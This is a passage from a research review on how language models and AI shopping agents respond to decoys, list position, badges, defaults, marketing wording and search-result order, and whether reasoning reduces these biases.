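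When GPT-4o rated articles over a sequence of four searches and had access to its earlier ratings, the decoy raised the target's rating on all three topics, by 0.33 to 0.49 points. When each search was a separate run, the increase was significant on only one topic. The crowd workers showed no significant effect on any topic across all sessions, though some subgroups showed one on single topics.

Liu and He conclude that models are more widely susceptible to decoys than people are, but their results varied a lot between models. The decoy raised GPT-4o-mini's rating of the target on one topic and lowered it by 0.51 points on another. With separate searches, the decoy lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating of the target on all three topics.

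The design also differs from a decoy experiment in two ways. The models rated articles instead of choosing between them, so regularity does not apply. And because the decoy replaced another article, often a credible one, the target may have scored higher only because it was no longer compared with that article. The effect is still worrying for anyone who uses a model to screen health information, since a false article should not become more believable because a worse one is next to it.

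### What 2026 adds

Strict decoy tests on 2026 models and shopping agents appear to be very rare. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) ran over 80,000 trials with 17 models acting as shoppers, but it focused on ratings, prices and persuasive nudges. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) built a dataset of 140,000 product choices, but each choice was between two products, and the variable was wording.

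More recent work has tested the stricter condition about odds. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between two investments and then added a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning. If D is the change in the log-odds between the original two investments, the score is

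2 / (1 + e^|D|)

so 1 means no change, and 0.5 means that the odds changed by a factor of 3.

| Model | Score | Approximate change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 1.5 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 3 times |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 3 times |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 6 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.12 | 15 times |

Such a change, like other shifts in scores, matters mainly when the model is nearly undecided. In Buchanan and Foster's result, the added investment was worse than both others and so had no target, which means the result is not a decoy effect. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of the change, and random variation lowers it for models whose probabilities had to be estimated from sampled answers.

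Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured which way an added option shifts the odds. They made 299,463 calls to jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that assigns texts to categories and gives a probability for each. When they added a label resembling the strongest wrong answer, the odds between the right answer and that wrong one moved by about 10% towards the right answer. This is a similarity effect; an attraction effect would have moved the odds towards the wrong answer. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong answer, the right answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%. It would have fallen to about 49% if the odds between the original two labels had stayed fixed. Changing the odds was the more sensible response in this case, because a second name for a wrong answer is not evidence against the right one.

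Even an unrelated label shifted the odds by more than they varied between repeated runs. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed the dependence on the menu but lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) found that the odds also depended on the menu in two more decision models. *Prism-1* (2026), which presents a model that scores each option separately, reports that someone who can add one option to the menus of other decision models can steer 4 to 34% of their decisions. This is a practical risk for an agent that picks software tools from a list that outsiders can add to.

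### When an extra option is informative

A decoy can lead a buyer to violate regularity without making a mistake, if the buyer learns something from it. Suppose someone is unsure whether B's 20 extra quality points are worth $150 or $250, and considers both equally likely. The expected value is $200, the same as the difference in price, so the buyer is undecided. The buyer then sees a laptop rated 85 and priced at $650. If shops are three times as likely to ask that price when the extra points are worth $250, the chance of the higher value rises to 75%. The expected value rises to $225, which makes B the better buy.

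The argument fails if B's manufacturer listed the decoy to make B look cheap, because the decoy's price then gives little information about the market. The argument is also weaker when the prompt already specifies what matters. The hiring prompts stated that both qualifications were equally important, so an inferior candidate added little information about how to weigh them.

An extra option can also change how much attention a buyer gives a price difference, even if the buyer learns nothing from it. The decoy widens the price range by $50, from $200 to $250, and leaves the quality range unchanged. Guo and colleagues describe two theories with opposite predictions. In one, a wider range draws more attention to price, which would help A. In the other, a wider range makes the $200 gap between A and B seem smaller, which would help B.

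Researchers could use three prompts to distinguish the effect of learning from error. The first offers only A and B. The second also offers only A and B, but begins by stating the full range of prices and ratings in the shop, including the decoy's combination of a $650 price and a rating of 85. The third gives the same information and also offers the decoy. A shift between the first two prompts would show the effect of the information. A further rise in B's share in the third would be much harder to defend, because that prompt adds only the option to choose the decoy, not new information.

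An even stricter test would state what quality is worth to the user. If each rating point is worth $8, A is worth $160 more than its price, B $120 more and the decoy $30 more. A is then the right answer on either menu, and a model that switches to B has made an error. A separate check would replace the decoy with one for A, such as a laptop at $450 with a rating of 65, and compare B's share under the two decoys. Both menus would have three options, so any general reaction to longer menus, including the 17-point drop from random choice, would largely cancel out.

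### Why the results vary more than those on anchoring

Decoy effects are harder to detect than anchoring effects. In an anchoring experiment, researchers can measure how far each estimate moves, and the expected direction is obvious. A decoy has to change which option the model picks, so its effect is easy to miss unless the two main options are closely matched. The effect also depends on exactly where the decoy lies, as in the mechanical engineer example. Each extra option multiplies the number of possible orders, which a careful study has to balance. Even in people, the effect is less reliable than its fame suggests, and Valkanova and Yordanov cite several failed attempts to reproduce it.

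Some researchers nevertheless treat the decoy effect as established in models. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) lists decoys as one of four ways sellers can exploit AI shoppers, citing Itzhak and colleagues, whose results were mostly negative or small. Guo and colleagues assume the opposite in their market model, where an AI agent always picks the best product for the buyer. Neither assumption has much support from tests of current shopping agents. There is good evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo show a decoy effect in hiring, but the evidence is too mixed to say that language models in general do.

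A model that ignores decoys could still create a decoy for its user. In Guo and colleagues' theory, an assistant correctly ranks the products and shows the shopper the best two. Some shoppers then buy the second-best because its lower price stands out next to the best one's, even though the loss in quality outweighs the saving.

When options have clear numerical features, software can remove strict decoys before the model sees the list by deleting any option that another beats on every feature the user cares about. This works without information about how the user weighs price against quality. The filter would remove the $650 laptop, but the prompt could still state the shop's price range. It would not remove a near-copy or an extreme option that makes another look moderate, because either could be the best choice for someone.

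## Position, defaults and endorsements when AI agents choose

Developers can filter decoys out of a list only if they control it. An AI agent that shops on someone else's website has to read the page as the shop designed it, and may buy something before its user has seen any alternatives. If the user types only "find me a good stapler", the rest of the prompt comes from the page, including the order of the products, the badges beside them, any option the shop has ticked in advance and the sellers' descriptions. The shop and its sellers, who want to make a sale, therefore supply most of the text that shapes the choice.

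A position effect is a change in an agent's choice caused only by where an option appears in a list or on a page. A nudge is a change in how a page presents the options, such as a default or a badge, without changing the options themselves.

### An online shop with random layouts

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to test AI shopping agents. Each page shows eight products of one kind, such as desk lamps or washing machines, in two rows of four. The agent gets a screenshot and an instruction to pick a good product for a typical person.

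The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product. On every page they shuffled the products' positions, randomly varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave random products one of three badges: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" or a notice that only a few were left. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made almost 4,000 choices. Because positions and badges were random, product quality cannot explain why the models more often chose products in the top row or with those badges.

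So many things changed at once that separating their effects takes a statistical model. Allouah and colleagues used a conditional logit, which gives each product a score:

U = row + column + badges + b₁ ln(price) + b₂ (rating) + b₃ ln(number of reviews) + a constant for the product

The chance that the agent chooses product j is then

Pr(j) = e^(Uⱼ) / Σₖ e^(Uₖ)

with the sum running over all eight products. This is the softmax formula at temperature 1, but the scores here are estimates from the agent's choices, not numbers from inside the language model. The formula assumes that the odds between two products do not depend on the other six, an assumption that decoys can break.

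For Claude Sonnet 4, the coefficient for the top row was 1.224. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top row adds that amount to its score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen over any other product by e^1.224, or 3.4. If all eight products were identical, each column would hold one product with a weight of 3.4 and one with a weight of 1, so the top row would get 3.4/(3.4 + 1), or 77%, of the choices, compared with 50% without a position effect.

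The same calculation, with the column coefficients included, gives the share of choices each position would receive on a page of identical products. An even split would give each position 12.5%.

| Model | Whole top row | Most-chosen place | Least-chosen place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
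| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. The top left corner would get 37% of GPT-4.1's choices and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4's, so no single position is best for every agent. Random variation cannot explain the preference for the top row. When the researchers repeated the experiment about seven weeks later, Claude Sonnet 4's coefficient was 1.250 and GPT-4.1's had moved from 1.045 to 1.076, both within the margin of error.

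### What a place or a badge is worth

The coefficients also show how large a price increase each advantage can offset. If a product moves to the top row and its price is multiplied by λ, its score for Claude Sonnet 4 stays the same when b₁ ln λ + 1.224 = 0. The price coefficient b₁ was −1.623, so λ = e^(1.224/1.623), or 2.13. The model would be equally likely to choose a $20 lamp in the bottom row and the same lamp at $42.50 in the top row. The top row offset a 91% price increase with GPT-4.1 and a 17% increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

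The figures for the first two models extrapolate beyond most of the data, since about two-thirds of the random price changes were between −26% and +35%. They still show that position affected these agents' choices more than most of the price differences in the experiment did.

Badges also had large effects. The next table shows how one change affects the selection rate of a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

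| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" badge | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The notice about low stock had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and slightly reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices.

These effects persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list of the same information, the form in which shops may soon supply their catalogues to agents. Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing a product were 7.5 times higher when the product was listed first than when it was listed last. GPT-4.1 also favoured first place, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured third. The "Overall Pick" badge had an even larger effect than in the screenshots, raising a 10% chance of selection to between 56% and 73%.

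### Model updates and instructions to ignore position

During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview version slightly disfavored products in the top row (coefficient −0.071), but the official release favored them (0.586). If all the products were identical, the top row's share would rise from 48% to 64%. With the same products on offer, the Fitbit Versa fitness watch lost 25 percentage points of market share, and a different desk lamp became the most popular.

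The official release's top-row share rose from 59% in August 2025 to 66% in late September, even though its name stayed the same. A seller who had studied either version would have had outdated information within weeks.

Most of the position effect remained when Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position. They added the sentence "Do not be influenced by the position of the product" and told the agent to judge only by things like the title, price and ratings. The top row's share fell from 78% to 74% in Claude Sonnet 4, from 75% to 73% in GPT-4.1 and from 66% to 60% in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers call the change in Claude Sonnet 4 statistically insignificant, though it is more than three times the standard error that their figures imply.

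Adding "The user is price sensitive" was a much better defence than telling the agent what to ignore. Claude Sonnet 4's price coefficient went from −1.74 to −5.64 and GPT-4.1's from −1.59 to −9.24, and the "Overall Pick" badge had almost no effect on either model. The top row still got about 65% of choices among identical products, but products are rarely identical, and price now outweighed position. By the same formula as before, the top row was worth only an 11% higher price with Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% with GPT-4.1.

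### When following a cue is a mistake

It is reasonable for an agent to respond to a cue that is relevant to what the user wants, such as a high average rating from thousands of buyers, which is evidence that a product works. The column where a product appears on the screen is not relevant, and different models favored different columns, so it is unlikely that they had learned a useful pattern.

Favoring the top rows is less clearly a mistake. Many real shops list their most popular or relevant products first, so an agent could sensibly expect something better there. That reason no longer applies once the prompt says to ignore position, and it could hardly justify paying twice the price. The "Overall Pick" badge is evidence of quality only to the extent that the shop awards it honestly, which the agent cannot check. The experiment assigned the badge at random, but nothing on the page revealed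 that.

Errors are clearest when a page has one right answer. Allouah and colleagues made all the listings identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 chose another listing in 28.7% of runs and GPT-4o in 71.7%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. In a similar test with one slightly cheaper listing, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Some of the agents' explanations attributed the lower price to a display error or a temporary discount. Others described the difference as too small to matter, even though the listings were otherwise identical.

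*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* takes almost the opposite view of ratings, treating strong reactions to them as a bias. Each of its 17 models compared two products from the same category, shown on separate pages of a simulated shop. The ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and the prices by at most 50%. In some runs, one page carried an extra sentence, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter had made the product a top pick. Thirty people made 50 choices each from the same material.

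The table gives the change in the chance of choosing a product, in percentage points, for five of the models and for people. In the "equal" columns, the researchers used pairs of products with the same rating and made their prices equal.

| Chooser | Higher rating | Lower price | Extra sentence | Extra sentence, equal | Viewed first | Viewed first, equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | 16.7 | −5.1 |
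| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 | 13.4 | −4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −9.2 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 | −2.0 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 88.8 | 92.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested | 4.0 | not tested |

A higher rating raised the chance that an option was chosen by 34 to 81 percentage points in 14 of the 17 models, compared with 5 points in people. The human figures are rough, and only the effect of the extra sentence was statistically significant, but the gap is too large for a small sample alone to explain.

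An agent that reacts more strongly than people do is not necessarily choosing worse. People choosing between two kettles may care about the colour or already own something by one of the brands, so a small gap in ratings decides few of their choices. An agent whose user has stated no preferences has much less to go on. Allouah and colleagues count it as rational for an agent to always pick the better-rated product when nothing else separates the two. Letting a trivial advantage in ratings outweigh a much lower price would be a mistake. The 17-model study offers some evidence of this mistake, because price mattered far more once the ratings were equal. With Llama 4 Maverick, the cheaper product's advantage rose from 30 points to 93.

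The extra sentences and the viewing order also had larger effects when little else distinguished the products. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly reacted to order at first, but when rating and price were equal, it was 47 percentage points less likely to choose a product it had viewed first. The p(1 − p) rule predicts this larger effect when the choice is close to even. The harm to the buyer is limited because both products have the same rating and price, but the seller whose product is viewed first loses many sales. GPT-4.1 Nano, by contrast, chose the first product almost every time, regardless of ratings and prices.

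The sentences also differed in how much useful information they contained. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" offers a saving, and a warning that the shop accepts no returns describes a real drawback. The Wirecutter claim had the largest effect, and it would be useful evidence if it were true, but the agents could not check it because they could not open a second website.

The user's stated preferences had a strong effect here too. In a test of six models, telling the agent that the user does not trust expert recommendations nearly eliminated the effect of the extra sentences. Telling it that the user highly values such recommendations made the agents follow the sentences almost every time.

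### Defaults and suggestions in a game with points

Choices in shopping studies rarely have a correct answer, so it is hard to tell how much a nudge worsens them. Cherep, Maes and Singh avoided this problem in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (PNAS, June 2026) by using a game that psychologists had already tested on people.

A player chooses one of several baskets, each holding between 0 and 10 of every kind of prize. The player knows what each prize is worth, for example 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points, but the contents of the baskets are hidden at first. Revealing how many of one prize a basket holds usually deducts 2 points. The prize values always add up to 30, so a basket with five of everything is worth 150 points, which is also the average for picking at random. The best strategy earns about 184 points. A good player checks the valuable prizes in a few baskets and then stops revealing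 more.

The researchers added four kinds of nudge. In the first, the game offers a default basket, the one with the most prizes in total, and the player can accept or decline it. In the second, the game suggests a random basket, either at the start or after the player has made a first choice, and reveals its largest count for free. In the third, checking one random prize takes 1 point instead of 3. In the fourth, the game shows six counts for free at the start, three of them chosen using a model of human decision-making to be as useful as possible. The table covers the first three.

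| Behaviour | People | Models that differed from people |
|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket | 88% | 100% in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini |
| Took a basket suggested at the start | 35% | Higher in at least eight models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini |
| Took a basket suggested late | 25% | 42% to 77% in many models, but 13% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7% in o3-mini |
| Checked the cheap prize first when another was worth more | 57% | 83% in GPT-4o, 86% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 95% in GPT-5 Mini |

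Without a default, people chose the same basket 51% of the time, so the default shifted their choices by 37 percentage points. Most models started near 51% and shifted by more than 37 points.

Accepting every default worked well in this game. People's average score rose from 161 to 175 points when a default was available, and nearly all the models scored between 175 and 179. A basket with many prizes is usually a good one, and accepting it at once saves the cost of looking. The same habit could do harm when a shop picks the default for its own benefit.

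Responses to the suggestions are better evidence of error. The suggested basket is random, so it is not especially good, although its one visible count makes it a little more attractive than the others. The timing of the suggestion should not matter much, yet o3-mini accepted far more early suggestions than people did and far fewer late ones. With suggestions, most models scored 137 to 166 points, compared with 171 and 174 for people. Some of those models had also trailed people without suggestions, so the suggestions do not explain the whole gap.

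The third nudge is the hardest to judge, because a discount on information is a real advantage. Suppose one prize is worth 16 points and takes 3 points to check, and another is worth 13 and takes 1. Starting with the second prize is suboptimal by the paper's definition, but it is sensible, which may be why 57% of people did it too.

The free counts test whether a player uses better information. People averaged 163 points when all six counts were random and 175 when the model of human decision-making had picked three of them. GPT-5 improved from 172 to 180, but GPT-4o mini stayed between about 130 and 138.

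The strongest models appear less susceptible to nudges in the published PNAS paper than in its preprint, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025). The preprint covered eight models: Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The PNAS paper adds Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 and o3. At their providers' default reasoning settings, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and o3 did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults, suggestions or a misleading discount on information. People accepted 88% of defaults, so a model that matches them still accepts most defaults.

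Newer models also kept defaults in a setting closer to real shopping. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026), agents bought six items for a dinner with friends from a simulated grocery shop, choosing between two products for each. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each of the three companies. Half of the agents in each group got nudges towards one set of products and half towards the other, so an agent that ignored the nudges would pick the nudged product 50% of the time on average. With reasoning switched off, the agents kept a preselected product 92% of the time and chose a product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction 96% of the time.

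The second figure is easier to defend because a satisfaction label gives a reason to prefer a product, while a pre-ticked box in a shop does not. The default was usually a good choice in the basket game and good only by chance in the grocery shop, but the agents kept it about as often in both.

### The wording of product descriptions

A seller on a large platform usually cannot control the layout or the badges, but can write the product description. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos, Dimitriou and colleagues (2025) gave models ten fictitious coffee machines, cameras or books in random order and asked for suggestions. The researchers rewrote one product's description at a time to include a common marketing technique and ran each version 100 times. The models were three sizes of Llama, Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

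Social proof, such as a claim that a product is a best seller, generally increased recommendations. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it raised the recommendation rate for eight of the ten cameras, by an average of 22 percentage points. Scarcity, such as a claim that only a few items are left, reduced recommendations or moved the product down the list. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it lowered the rate for six of the ten coffee machines, by an average of 13.5 points. Describing a product as exclusive reduced recommendations even more. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it lowered the rate for all ten cameras, by an average of 45 points.

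Marketers use scarcity to make people hurry, which a model has no reason to do. A model may reasonably avoid recommending a product that could be sold out by the time the user reads the answer, or one that the user might not be allowed to buy. The result also fits the ACES experiment, where the low-stock notice had either no clear effect or a negative one.

The averages overstate the typical effect because they include only products with a statistically significant change. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, social proof raised the rate for five of the ten coffee machines by an average of 10.6 points. If the rates for the other five did not change, the average across all ten was about 5 points.

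Filandrianos and colleagues either halved a coffee machine's price without mentioning the cut, or kept the full price and advertised a discount in the description. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the advertised discount raised the recommendation rate of five machines by an average of 37 points. The real price cut changed the rate of three machines, by an average of 1 point. The half-price machine was the better deal even if the model read the listed price as the price before the discount, because the advertised discounts averaged about 26%.

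Instructing the models to act as neutral recommenders and focus on product features did not reliably reduce the effects. They were weaker on real Amazon listings for laptops and dog chews, where fewer products moved. Real descriptions are much longer and already full of sales talk, so one more claim has less influence. Results for short, fictitious descriptions are therefore a poor guide to how much a real seller would gain.

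### The order of search results

Agents also choose which sources to believe. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with invented facts that no model could have memorised. One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The agent can make up to three tool calls, each to search a small collection of documents or open one in full. The first page of results always has three documents, one supporting the right name, one supporting a wrong name and one irrelevant. The researchers swapped the order of the two that support a name and compared the agent's final answers.

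Putting the wrong document first increased wrong answers in nine of the ten models.

| Model | Increase in wrong answers, agent searches | Increase, all evidence supplied | Declined to choose while searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 points | 0.5 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
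| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 14% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 89% |

The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, had too many missing responses to establish even the direction of the effect. GLM-5's effect was small partly because it declined to choose in 89% of runs, which is a sensible response to two contradictory documents.

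When Xiao and Yu instead put all the evidence into the prompt, with no searching, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next. Searching may not be the cause of this difference, because the two conditions also differ in how much evidence the model sees. The first page of search results has one document for each name, so a model that stops there faces a tie that position can break. The full evidence has five documents, and in the paper's worked example three of them support the right name and two the wrong one, so a model that reads all five can go with the majority. A fairer test would supply the same two conflicting documents in full. Xiao and Yu also warn that the available evidence differs between the conditions, and they present the comparison as one between whole settings.

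The models seem to err for different reasons, judging by which documents they opened. When the wrong document came first, Claude Opus 5 opened the right one in 58 of 200 runs and gave the wrong name in none of those 58, compared with 43% of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 opened the right document in 181 runs and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them, so reading it was not enough for that model. More reading might fix Claude Opus 5's errors, but these figures do not prove it because the agents chose which documents to open.

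### Consequences for sellers, platforms and users

Sellers can gain market share by making small edits to product titles, but not reliably. Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title in each category, using only true features, and measured the product's market share before and after. The average gain was 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1, but three-quarters of the edits made no statistically significant difference. One desk mat with a new title gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller's title changed at a time, so the gains might shrink if every seller edited theirs.

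For platforms, the value of an advertisement depends on which agent reads it. An advertisement gives a product a better position but adds a "Sponsored" badge. With Claude Sonnet 4, a sponsored product in the top row had about 3 times the odds of being chosen (e^(1.224 − 0.135)) as the same product without a badge in the bottom row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the better position barely made up for the badge. With GPT-4.1, in the plain text list, the badge lowered a product's odds so much that a sponsored product in first place had only half the odds of an unsponsored one in last place.

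The badge that the shop itself awards has a far stronger effect, so the shop can influence what agents buy and has a reason to do so for its own benefit. A shop could also shuffle the list separately for each agent, as the experimenters did. This would stop one seller from always getting the best place, though it would not make any single choice better.

A simpler option is for users to say what they care about. If a user asks only for "a good stapler", the agent has to choose using whatever is on the page. Stating a priority, such as price, reduced the influence of badges and position more than any warning about them did. But in the 17-model study, agents given a preference tended to follow it and ignore almost everything else, so a user who mentions only a tight budget may get the cheapest stapler, however poor its reviews.

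## Whether reasoning and training reduce the effects, and how human they are

Two studies from 2026 tested whether models that reason before answering are harder to sway with irrelevant details, such as a badge or a stray number. They looked at different kinds of decision, and their results conflict. Ge and colleagues found that the way a prompt presented gambles had almost no effect on which ones reasoning models chose. Kraishan found that reasoning models making business decisions were no less biased than conversational ones.

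### Three gambles and thirty business decisions

Every question in the gambling study came from three pairs of options. An option's expected value is its payoff multiplied by its probability, which gives the average payoff over many plays. The first pair offers an 80% chance of $5,000, with an expected value of $4,000, or a certain $3,500. The expected values in each of the other two pairs differ by less than $1. One pair offers a 33% chance of $100 or a 34% chance of $96, and the other offers a 10% chance of $7 or a 20% chance of $4.

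Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people and with a hypothetical agent that always chooses the option with the higher expected value. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent's choices, while the conversational models' correlations were below 0.5.

The result on gains and losses needs more care. In the disease problem, both wordings describe the same outcomes. Here the loss questions turn winnings into real losses, such as an 80% chance of losing $5,000 against a certain loss of $3,500. For one pair of options, the consistency score is

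1 − |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

where p is the chance of choosing the gamble. A chooser scores 1 if its choice flips when gains become losses.

| Chooser | Gain question | Loss question | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the higher expected value | Gamble | Certain loss | 1 |
| Follows the human pattern in prospect theory | Certain gain | Gamble | 1 |
| Always avoids risk | Certain gain | Certain loss | 0 |

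The cautious chooser scores 0 although it has done nothing irrational, while the textbook human pattern gets the maximum score. The conversational models' low scores may therefore reflect consistent caution, and it is less surprising that the human participants outscored them. The finding that option order hardly affected the reasoning models is stronger evidence that reasoning protects a model from presentation effects.

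Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. The biases were anchoring, gain-loss framing, loss aversion, escalation of commitment (persisting with a failing project because of past investment), availability (judging an event more likely because examples come easily to mind) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits an existing belief). Seven models gave 12,350 answers. The table shows the average shift in answers between the two versions of a scenario, as a share of the answer scale and regardless of direction.

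| Reasoning model | Shift | Comparison model | Shift | Reasoning tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.299 | The same model, thinking off | 0.243 | 116–118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.275 | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.249 | 1,555–1,617 |
| Qwen3, thinking version | 0.301 | Qwen3, instruct version | 0.287 | 1,321–1,440 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored slightly higher with thinking on, using 437 to 620 reasoning tokens per run. None of the four differences was statistically significant. In the pooled results, the reasoning models shifted 0.031 more than their comparison models, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074. No model's shifts reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer.

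### Why the two studies disagree

GPT-5.1 hardly reasoned in Kraishan's experiment, using about 118 tokens whatever the limit, because the service that forwarded the requests converted each limit into an effort setting. Such short reasoning could explain GPT-5.1's result, but not the result for DeepSeek-R1, which used over 1,500 tokens per run. Reasoning for far longer than any model did in this experiment might still help.

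The small number of scenarios seriously weakens claims about any single bias, but it matters less for the overall comparison, which uses all 30. The lower end of the pooled interval corresponds to a reduction of only about 4% in the comparison models' shifts, so a large average benefit from reasoning is unlikely for scenarios like these, although an improvement on one bias could still cancel out a deterioration on another. The gambling study used only three pairs of gambles, and its statistical checks resampled the answers to those same pairs, so they cannot show that the result would hold for other gambles.

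The best explanation for the studies' different results is the kind of task. Both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, and both models came close to the imaginary chooser on the gambles. In a gamble, a calculation gives the same answer whichever option comes first. There is no such calculation for how much of a budget to spend on promotion, so a model's reasoning may build an argument around whatever the prompt mentions.

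Other results fit this explanation. In SynAnchors, where most questions have a correct answer, Qwen3-235B-A22B with thinking on had the smallest share of anchored questions, while in the advice study GPT-5 changed a third of its recommendations between gain and loss wording. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, models chose between standard and premium products after reading a cue about the purchase, such as whether it was a treat or a routine replacement. Reasoning first did not make four Qwen3 models less sensitive to the cues, and it made the 8B and 14B versions more sensitive. But the cues do give some information about what the buyer wants, so responding to them isn't necessarily a mistake.

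The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. The five loss aversion scenarios account for roughly a third or more of the total shift in Kraishan's data, and on these the models moved against the human pattern. Kraishan suggests that a chooser maximising expected value would produce this reversal. But such a chooser would change its answer only if the two versions of a scenario differed in something relevant, so if the suggestion is right, the benchmark counts sound arithmetic as bias. Reasoning models would then score worse on these scenarios for being good at arithmetic, which could hide an improvement elsewhere. Repeating the comparison without the five scenarios would test this.

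### Mathematical training, or just calculating first

Ge and colleagues attribute the gap between their two clusters to training in mathematical reasoning. They compared conversational versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B with versions trained for mathematics or reasoning, and the latter chose the option with the higher expected value much more consistently. The Olmo pair complicates this explanation. Its developers built the conversational version from the reasoning version's first training stage, so it had already had some reasoning training, but it still behaved like a conversational model. Later training stages made no systematic difference to either version.

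Calculating before answering may matter as much as the training. In one condition, asking for "A" or "B" plus a brief mathematical explanation often made conversational models' choices less rational than asking for a one-sentence explanation did. But a model that follows the prompt's order picks a letter before calculating anything. Asking conversational models to calculate first would show how much of the gap comes from the order of the reply.

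The advantage of reasoning also shrank when the calculation became harder. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, every leading model's choices became less like those of the imaginary chooser. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large for the conversational models and most of the smaller reasoning models.

### Restating the anchor

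Kraishan also tested adding one line that told the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five anchoring scenarios (p = .057). With only five scenarios, a simple test that considers the direction of each change but not its size cannot give a p-value below .0625, even when all five agree.

Telling the models to restate the anchor lowered the average anchoring score by 0.015, from about 0.163, so roughly nine-tenths of the effect remained. Anchoring fell in five of the seven models and rose in DeepSeek-V3. The instruction takes almost no effort to try, but the experiment did not compare it with an equally long instruction unrelated to the numbers, so the benefit may not come from restating the anchor. Kraishan contrasts the result with longer reasoning, which did not reliably reduce anchoring, but the restatement effect was not statistically significant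 either.

### What instruction training changes

Developers first train a base model to continue large amounts of text (pretraining), then train it to follow instructions, often using human ratings of its answers. In a 2023 study, Itzhak and colleagues examined the decoy effect and two other biases in models before and after this second stage.

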